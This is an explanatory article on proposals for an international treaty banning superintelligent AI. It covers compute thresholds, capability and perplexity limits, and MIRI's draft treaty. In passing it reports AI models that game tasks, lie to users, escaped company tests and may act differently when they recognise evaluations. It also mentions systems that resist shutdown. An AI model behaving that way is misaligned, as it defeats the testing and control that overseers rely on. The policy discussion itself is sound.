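# An International Treaty Banning Superintelligent AI, and the Case For and Against a Global AI Watchdog

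## Background: superintelligence, computing power and how treaties work

An international ban on superintelligence is a proposed treaty under which states would forbid building artificial intelligence (AI) substantially smarter than humans until certain conditions were met. No such treaty exists. Campaigners, scientists and some legislators support the idea. A partly different group, which includes several governments, wants an international watchdog, a body with some power to set standards for advanced AI, inspect it or report on it. People often treat the two proposals as one because both borrow from nuclear arms control, but either could exist without the other.

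In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement that called for a ban on superintelligence but did not name an agency to oversee it. The ban would be lifted only with strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Two years earlier, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had proposed an international authority that could inspect the largest AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. They wanted superintelligence to go ahead, and wrote that stopping it would need something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might not work. Scher and colleagues work at the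 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that argues for a ban. Their draft treaty both prohibits superintelligence and sets up a technical body to check that nobody is building it.

### What the terms mean

Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at about human level across all cognitive domains. There is no agreed test for either. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to arrive first. They worry about it mainly because an AGI that could do AI research might shorten the time to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

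The term "superintelligence" has become ambiguous since late September 2026, when official US documents began using "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, including chatbots and military software. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains that SI is what most people call AI. When President Donald Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" in November, he appeared to mean the whole technology rather than a machine that outthinks humanity.

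A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship in 2023, was a frontier model then but is far from one now.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers train frontier models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Today's models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. In the main training run, the network receives text and predicts what comes next. Software measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this step across trillions of words. The run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

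In the next stage, called post-training, developers reward the model for helpful answers, working code or correct solutions to hard problems, and train it to avoid outputs they want to prevent. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. Running the finished model for users is called inference. It uses the same kind of chips as training, so an inspector who finds a hall full of chips in use cannot tell from that alone whether they are training a model or running one.

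People cannot read a model's finished weights the way they read a program. Researchers can link some features inside a model to certain inputs or outputs, but they cannot say for certain why it made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. This makes it hard to solve the problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A developer cannot write a goal directly into the weights and can only reward behaviour that looks right. Scher and colleagues point out that current models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to stop this.

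The usual measure of a model's size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights in use by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six, because each token costs about two operations per weight to process and about four more to learn from. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would need

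6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is a six followed by 24 zeros.

Some models from 2025 fall in that range. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of the draft treaty, GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers had trained about 30 such models by 2025. Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates, since the leading companies seldom publish their own.

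The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that is commonly used as a yardstick for computing power, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. By a rough calculation, 1,000 H100s running at 40% of that speed would take nearly four months to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Sixteen, about as many as a well-funded university laboratory has, would take some 20 years. Training at this scale is hard to do by accident and, with present methods, hard to do cheaply. Sixteen H100s alone cost around $500,000 in 2025.

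A model's capabilities depend on research as well as compute. DeepSeek-R1 took less than half as much compute to train as GPT-4, but it is much better at mathematics and programming because of better algorithms and data. Algorithms and data keep improving, so a legal limit on training FLOP permits more capable models every year unless someone lowers it. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some kinds of AI research as well as large training runs.

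### Why chips are the easiest part to control

A finished AI model is a file, and once its weights leave the developer's control nobody can recall them, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* observes. Algorithms spread even more easily, in papers and in people's heads. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that use a lot of power and depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, and only a few firms make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A government with authority over any one of these companies can slow the supply to everybody else, or at least count what the company ships. MIRI describes the supply chain in much the same way, though it campaigns for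 a ban and this concentration supports its case. The concentration is real, but Huawei also designs AI chips, which Chinese factories make, and the chips Nvidia has already sold are spread over data centres around the world. States already use their control over the supply chain, but so far they have used it against each other. VOA notes that Washington restricts China's access to high-end chips while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200.

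### How a treaty binds, and whom

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties and defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states under international law. Companies cannot be parties, so a ban would apply to OpenAI or DeepSeek only through the laws that the United States or China passed to carry it out.

A state normally joins a treaty in two steps, signing and then ratifying. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, when a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to its terms, but it does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. By ratifying, the state consents to be bound, usually after domestic approval. An American president needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. A state that did not sign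 in time can accede, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

Even then the treaty may not yet be in force. Many treaties enter into force only after a fixed number of states have ratified them, and they take effect only for states that have consented, according to Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022). Diplomats adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, although American officials treat much of it as customary law. AI changes so fast that a delay that long would be a serious defect in a ban, which would need either to require very few ratifications or to include some interim arrangement.

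Parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention (United Nations *Treaty Series*, 1980), a treaty cannot create obligations for a non-member without its consent, and Article 35 requires the non-member to accept any such obligation expressly and in writing. If the United States and China ratified a ban and a third country with a large data centre did not, that country could train any AI system it liked without breaking the treaty. The members could withhold chips or impose sanctions, and Scher and colleagues think that pressure and incentives from the two powers would bring in nearly every country, though this is a political forecast and does not rest on treaty law.

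Members can also leave. Most arms-control treaties have an exit clause with a notice period, which is three months in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and twelve in MIRI's draft. Where a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it requires at least twelve months' notice. The length of the notice period matters because a large training run takes months. If the period were short, a state could leave and have a forbidden model nearly ready before the others had agreed on a response. Under MIRI's draft, the twelve months would be used to make sure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

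### What an agency can do that a text cannot

A treaty's text fixes its members' duties at the time of agreement, and changing them usually requires the members' consent again. An agency has staff who can inspect a data centre repeatedly, keep one state's confidential information from its rivals, and raise a suspicion with the accused government before it becomes a diplomatic crisis. If its members allow it, an agency can also revise technical limits. This matters for any limit measured in FLOP, because each year better algorithms let developers build more capable systems within the same limit. An agency can act only within its mandate, however. States create it by treaty, fund it and decide how far its inspectors may go, and the most powerful states usually keep the decision about punishment for themselves.

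Nearly every proposal for governing superintelligence refers to two nuclear precedents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, commits member states without nuclear weapons never to acquire them, and all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons.

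The IAEA is more than a decade older than the treaty it is best known for policing, and in its early years it had no general ban to enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Someone who wants "an IAEA for AI" may therefore want superintelligence banned, or may want it built under supervision.

### Why governments took up the question in 2026

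Specialists had argued over these questions for years before many heads of government showed an interest. Three leaders raised concerns about AI during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly in 2017, and 135 did in September 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Between those meetings, AI agents escaped from company tests and reached outside computer systems, and developers began to give their models a growing share of the work of building the next ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could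 outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham published the letter on 30 November and wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* now accepts that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, though the company wants those limits to move as safety techniques improve. A week before Burnham published the letter, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states at a summit in Barbados to begin talks on a shared framework for AI risk with independent oversight, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. The summit did not set out to adopt a treaty or any binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze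 controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The British and UN initiatives are closer to a watchdog than a ban, and both depend on the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs both countries on board, and Trump has dismissed the need for such guardrails.

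## What exactly would be banned

Campaigners who want to restrain AI ask for at least five measures, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody makes a further decision.

Under a permanent ban, superintelligence stays illegal until lawmakers repeal the law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban for the United States in September 2026. Their bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

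A conditional ban has no end date either, but its authors state in advance what would lift it. MIRI's draft treaty works this way.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When a fixed-length pause like this ends, work resumes even if nobody has made it safer.

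Pacing keeps development legal but limits its speed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing, according to El Patagónico's *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo*. Both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic supported the request. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign by popular video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. OpenAI had suggested a form of pacing in 2023, a cap on how much the capability of the best models may grow each year.

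Finally, a government can ban particular uses or designs, however intelligent the system is. Signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 oppose systems that copy themselves or resist being switched off, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They also want a conditional ban on superintelligence. Many campaigners combine demands in this way, so it is hard to tell from a signature alone what would satisfy a signatory.

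### The October 2025 statement

The best-known call for a conditional ban is the 30-word Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control (the full text is in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". More than 32,000 people had signed by the time the AI blogger thezvi wrote about the statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's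 former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether he is right depends on whether developers could meet the two conditions. If they could, the prohibition would work like a very strict licensing rule; otherwise, it would amount to a permanent ban.

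The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition is met. Scientific consensus could mean a report by a government-appointed panel, a survey of researchers or a regulator's finding, and these might well disagree. Somebody would also have to decide whether to count scientists employed by AI companies, who know the systems best but have the most to gain from a finding of consensus. The consensus must be that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is partly a prediction about the builders, so agreement that some method of control works would not be enough.

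Public buy-in is easier to measure but no easier to define. The institute's own polling found that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, thezvi reports, but a later poll could show the opposite. It is unclear whether a poll would be enough or a vote would be needed, and in which countries. A superintelligence built in one country would affect people in all of them, and no procedure exists for asking them. If the public changed its mind after the ban had been lifted and a superintelligence built, withdrawing consent might no longer have any effect.

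Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected to the conditions more than to the ban. He said he would have kept quiet about a plain "we shouldn't do this ever", but he did not see how existing research could continue in practice under a rule of "until proven safe". He also thought any working version of the policy would look much less attractive than the statement. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

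Tegmark's point defends a public statement well, but it does not help treaty drafters, who must eventually supply the definitions. An inspector can check a child's age against a birth certificate, but nothing comparable exists for an AI system that nobody has built yet.

MIRI's draft comes closer to specifying who would decide when to lift the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting them might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. In practice governments would decide, because the United States and China could each veto a higher limit on training. Either country could therefore keep the ban in place on its own, regardless of what scientists or the public thought.

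### Why a law needs a stand-in

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. The definition makes clear what they fear, but an inspector cannot use it as a test. Only the destruction itself would prove conclusively that a system met the definition, and before training begins there is no system to examine.

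Article II of the draft treaty creates a legal presumption that any AI development breaking the treaty's limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. Nobody has to prove what the developer intended or what the model would have been able to do, only that the developer crossed a measurable limit.

The effect of a ban depends on what it measures and where it sets the limit. A measurable stand-in for superintelligence will forbid some harmless systems and permit some dangerous ones, and a change that reduces one kind of error usually increases the other. Campaigners, legislators and companies have proposed four main stand-ins.

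### Training compute

MIRI's draft uses the number of operations that go into training. Its limits are as follows.

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run beforehand; inspectors must approve it and may monitor it |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
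| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, which assumes the chips run at their full rated speed. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take about two and a half weeks. Either way, a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. Existing models have a separate limit because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot stop people from using those weights, but it can try to stop anyone from turning them into much stronger models.

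Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, whereas anyone can estimate beforehand how many operations the training will take. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a precedent from arms control. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so the parties did not have to argue about what counted as a large bomb. But training compute is much less closely related to danger than a bomb's yield is to the damage it does, and Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses.

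The relation also changes every year. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three a year, as algorithms improved. Suppose that a certain result now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap. It becomes legal once algorithms are a hundred times more efficient, which at that rate takes

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

If efficiency improved sixfold each year, perhaps because AI systems were doing much of the research, it would take about 2.6 years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 on its own. Another jump of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to about 2.4.

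The technical body could lower the cap to keep up, but it would have to divide the cap by three every year to hold capability constant. A cap that began at 10²⁴ would fall to 10²² after 4.2 years, an amount sixteen H100s can reach in about a week. A few years later, the ban would have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think nobody should, which is their main reason for restricting research as well. If restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 1.5 times a year, the cap would take more than eleven years to fall by the same factor of 100.

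However, the calculation only gives the date when a model like today's best would become legal, and today's best models are not superintelligent. If superintelligence needed 10²⁸ FLOP with present methods, the cap would block it for about 8.4 years at the threefold rate. Nobody knows the real figure, or whether there is one, so governments cannot know how much time a cap on compute would give them.

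The draft's training thresholds also don't limit inference compute, the computing power used to run a model after it has been trained. Some models now do better when they work on a problem for longer, which uses more inference compute.

### Measured capabilities

The obvious alternative is to test what a system can do and forbid it if it can do too much. Sanders and Casar take this route, and small changes in their bill's wording affect which systems it would ban. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 3 September. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That would include AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that it includes models already on sale. The definition they presented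 to the press on 23 September, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, was narrower, covering AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, which is close to MIRI's definition and just as hard to test.

A capability limit targets what people worry about, and better algorithms do not weaken it. But developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a test that reveals a superintelligence comes too late to prevent one. Sanders and Casar seem to anticipate this, since the new federal agency they propose would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This would work only if people were still able to destroy it.

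Inspectors could test a model at intervals during training and halt the run at the first worrying result, as MIRI's draft provides for the runs it permits. A legislature could also ban models well short of superintelligence, such as those able to carry out AI research without human help. Both ideas depend on good tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. He also points out that tests go out of date. Those that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless for GPT-4, which got nearly everything right.

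### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, points out that "human-level" is a poor legal term because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. He breaks the idea into three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He reserves the term AGI for systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable humans, and superintelligence for systems far beyond that. He would prohibit both, so his ban starts at a lower level of capability than the one in the October 2025 statement.

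He calls what remains legal "Tool AI". A tool may be superhuman in one field, or broad but dependent on constant human direction. It may not combine high levels of all three properties. This scheme is attractive because it explains what people would keep. A chess program or a system that reads X-rays would stay legal no matter how good it gets.

The definition's weak point is autonomy, which is not a fixed feature of a model. The same weights can answer one question at a time, or work alone for hours inside a program that keeps feeding the output back in and gives the model access to other software. A customer could therefore turn a legal tool into an illegal one after buying it, without a large training run. Autonomy and generality also have no accepted unit of measurement. Besides the definition, Aguirre would impose hard caps on the compute used for both training and running AI. He would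 use the three properties mainly to decide who faces strict liability (liability for harm without proof of negligence) and how heavy the regulation should be.

### Prediction error

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a yardstick that AI companies already use internally. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-perplexity is the average, over all *N* tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

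log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(actual next token).

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% probability would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 37% would score 0.99.

OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Below 0.8, the company saw what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit. This would pace development rather than ban it, and he named neither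 a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

A legal limit on perplexity would fix the worst fault of a compute cap, which is that it weakens as algorithms improve. An algorithm that produces a better predictor also lowers perplexity, so the limit would not weaken in the same way. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error, which developers track throughout a training run, so they could stop when they reached the limit.

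Pachocki himself lists four problems with using perplexity as a measure. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also does not reflect advances made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason step by step, which drastically raises capability. Finally, because some of any text is unpredictable, the score has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, small improvements in the score would accompany large leaps in intelligence.

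For a ban, the most serious of these problems is that perplexity misses gains from later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same perplexity. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

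Companies now want their scores to be low. A legal limit that halted projects with low scores would also give companies a reason to choose a dataset, or a way of dividing text into tokens, that made their models look worse. An inspector would need a common test text that no developer had seen or could influence.

### Three hard cases

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the cap in MIRI's draft. Under that draft, nobody could train it again, and anyone improving the existing model could use only about 2.5% of the original compute. Nobody claims that R1 is superintelligent, but Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the level at which they expect danger. R1 would clearly be legal under the October 2025 statement's definition. thezvi, who signed the statement, argues that a reasonable version of it would hardly affect AI development for years if critics are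 right that superintelligence is not close. MIRI's version would stop frontier training the day it took effect, which people who signed the statement have not necessarily agreed to.

A protein model that predicts how molecules fold better than any biologist, and can do nothing else, is superhuman but not a superintelligence. Aguirre's definition handles this case best, because the model has neither generality nor autonomy. An inspector would learn nothing about it by measuring perplexity on computer code. If its training took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's draft would forbid it unless the technical body used its power to exempt areas such as medical technology. Someone might still use the model to design a pathogen. A rule against that belongs in a list of forbidden uses, like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, which would prohibit using AI to design biological or nuclear weapons.

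The most difficult case is a swarm, say 100,000 copies of an agent that is about as capable as a good human professional. No single copy is superintelligent, but together, working day and night and sharing everything they learn, they might outperform any company or ministry. Aguirre lists the ability to form such groups among the reasons superintelligent systems would be so powerful. Copying a model requires no training, so a cap on training compute does not restrict the size of the swarm. Perplexity is the same for one copy as for 100,000, and tests of a single agent would also miss the swarm. Aguirre's cap on running AI would at least limit how many copies could work at once. The early wording of the Sanders–Casar bill would have covered each agent, because it "matches" human performance. Under the later wording, a court would have to decide whether the swarm is one system. The difficulty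 of covering swarms is a strong practical argument for drawing the line at AGI instead of superintelligence, although that would forbid much more.

### When the US government says "Super Intelligence"

Negotiators would also have to deal with a change in what "superintelligence" means in the United States, one of the two countries whose agreement matters most. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would now use "super" in place of "artificial", because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. He added that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams concluded that he did not know the term already had a technical meaning. Sanders and Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence the day after the speech.

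The same VOA article that uses "SI" for all AI also quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, calling for a ban on artificial superintelligence. A reader who took the two terms to mean the same thing would think she wanted to outlaw chatbots. Readers could also make the opposite mistake. Trump and six technology executives signed what *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) calls a one-page voluntary pledge. The pledge's name suggests a limit on machines smarter than people, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as an agreement to establish safety standards and best practices.

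Drafters could easily fix this ambiguity in a treaty by defining superintelligence in the text or avoiding the word, since the Vienna Convention gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one. The ambiguity is harder to resolve in politics. Trump says that his government opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, and other governments would have to ask whether that rules out a ban on superintelligence in the narrow, technical sense.

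## What a full draft treaty contains

Two of the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft treaty set limits on training. The other thirteen create institutions, control chips and research, and set rules for amending or leaving the treaty. MIRI's technical governance team published the draft in November 2025. The paper by Scher and colleagues appeared in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in July 2026. That version omits the treaty text, which is in an appendix to the full version.

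This draft is the most complete text of its kind, but no government has negotiated any of it. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example of what states might sign if they feared superintelligence, and they expect that in practice its provisions would be split among several agreements. States regulate nuclear weapons this way, through the IAEA's founding treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreements such as START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 to cut their arsenals.

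The draft comes with a historical precedent for nearly every article. They show that states have accepted similar duties before, which is some evidence that they could do so again, but they don't show that the duties would work for AI. In a 2025 talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the lead author asked his audience to treat the precedents as an answer to the charge that regulating AI is crazy, not as a promise that it would be easy.

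### The duty not to build

Under Article I, a party may not develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to, and must prevent everyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Nobody knows at what point progress would become irreversible, so the article also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Parties must support, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures that other parties take against development in countries outside the treaty.

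The ban is modeled on Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promise not to give their weapons to anyone or help others make them. Scher and colleagues wanted a stronger duty because they think a single superintelligence could be fatal, whereas the world has survived four countries acquiring nuclear weapons outside that treaty. As a precedent for banning something that does not exist yet, they cite the international protocol on blinding laser weapons. The precedent is weak because the protocol prohibits using and transferring such lasers but not testing them.

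### A council of two

An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its initial members are the United States and China, and it acts only when all members agree. The council sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of the technical body and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Only council members fund the regular budget.

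The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. It has divisions for tracking chips, checking their use, controlling research, collecting information from governments, testing new models, finance and legal matters. Its Director-General serves a four-year term and can serve a second. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

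Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members, most in elected or rotating seats. START and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they also cite, are much closer precedents, because Washington and Moscow checked each other's compliance without an agency in between. MIRI's draft similarly has the United States and China each use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and it gives both countries everything the technical body learns.

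Because the council's decisions must be unanimous, neither the United States nor China can loosen the ban alone. But the same rule applies to challenge inspections, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model these inspections, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council's members vote to stop it. A council of two cannot copy this, because any voting rule would let either the accused member block the inspection or the accuser order it alone.

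The dispute procedure also comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it gives a state five days to explain itself after a complaint instead of ten. If the council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions and, as a last resort, recommend force. For the use of force, Scher and colleagues point to the Security Council's powers under the UN Charter.

### Chips and research

Article V covers any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Each party has 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find all such clusters on its territory and gather them into sites that it declares to the technical body and opens to inspectors. It must then update its register of chips every 90 days. A large data centre can stay where it is, under monitoring. Companies keep their property, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely. The technical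 body must approve every transfer in advance, and broken chips count as working until it certifies their destruction.

States have made inventories like this before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the great powers' largest warships, and START I made the United States and the Soviet Union exchange the locations of their strategic weapons. But warships are easier to find than a rack of 17 chips. In another appendix, Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of 16 to 100 H100s would take up to two years to register. A state could follow that timetable and still be in breach of Article V from day 121. Negotiators could fix this with staggered deadlines, which the commentary on the article discusses.

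Further articles require monitoring of chip factories and chip use. Their precedents include the INF Treaty's inspections of former missile plants and the cameras and seals the IAEA keeps at nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues cite START I again as a precedent for tests of new AI models, because it required each side to share the data its missiles transmitted in test flights.

Article VIII restricts research that would bring general-purpose AI much closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also restricts research on training AI across scattered, unmonitored chips and on better chip designs and manufacturing methods. The technical body classifies each restricted activity as "controlled", meaning it may continue under supervision, or "prohibited". Parties may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, the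 climate and robots for specific tasks stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities. People could also keep using today's chatbots.

The main precedent here is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produces it. American courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case. A law against publishing a better training algorithm would probably face the same challenge, and the government would be in a weaker position because nuclear weapons research began inside a secret state programme, while AI researchers have published their methods for decades and most of those methods have harmless uses.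 For the checks on researchers, the draft's precedents include a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

### Changing the treaty and leaving it

The council can amend any article if its members agree. Other parties may suggest amendments, but the council need not adopt them, and amendments take effect without the other parties' ratification. All parties may attend a review conference every three years. The conference is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members meet every five years and have never amended its text.

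Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft treaty has no end date and lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The convention requires 90 days' notice, but the draft requires twelve months, a period Scher and colleagues took from the Outer Space Treaty. In that time, the departing state must move every covered chip cluster and its advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory to a place the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues found no precedent for this requirement. The clause responds to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

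The clause might work against a small country. But it would require the United States or China to dismantle its own data centres just when it trusted the treaty least, and only the other superpower could make it comply. The draft also has no rule for what happens to a two-member council when one member leaves. Scher and colleagues mention arrangements that would bind a superpower more tightly than a promise, such as switches that let each power permanently disable the other's chips, or placing the data centres in third countries. They left these out in favour of what they call minimal deterrence.

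### The path to the treaty

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all of this at once. They sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

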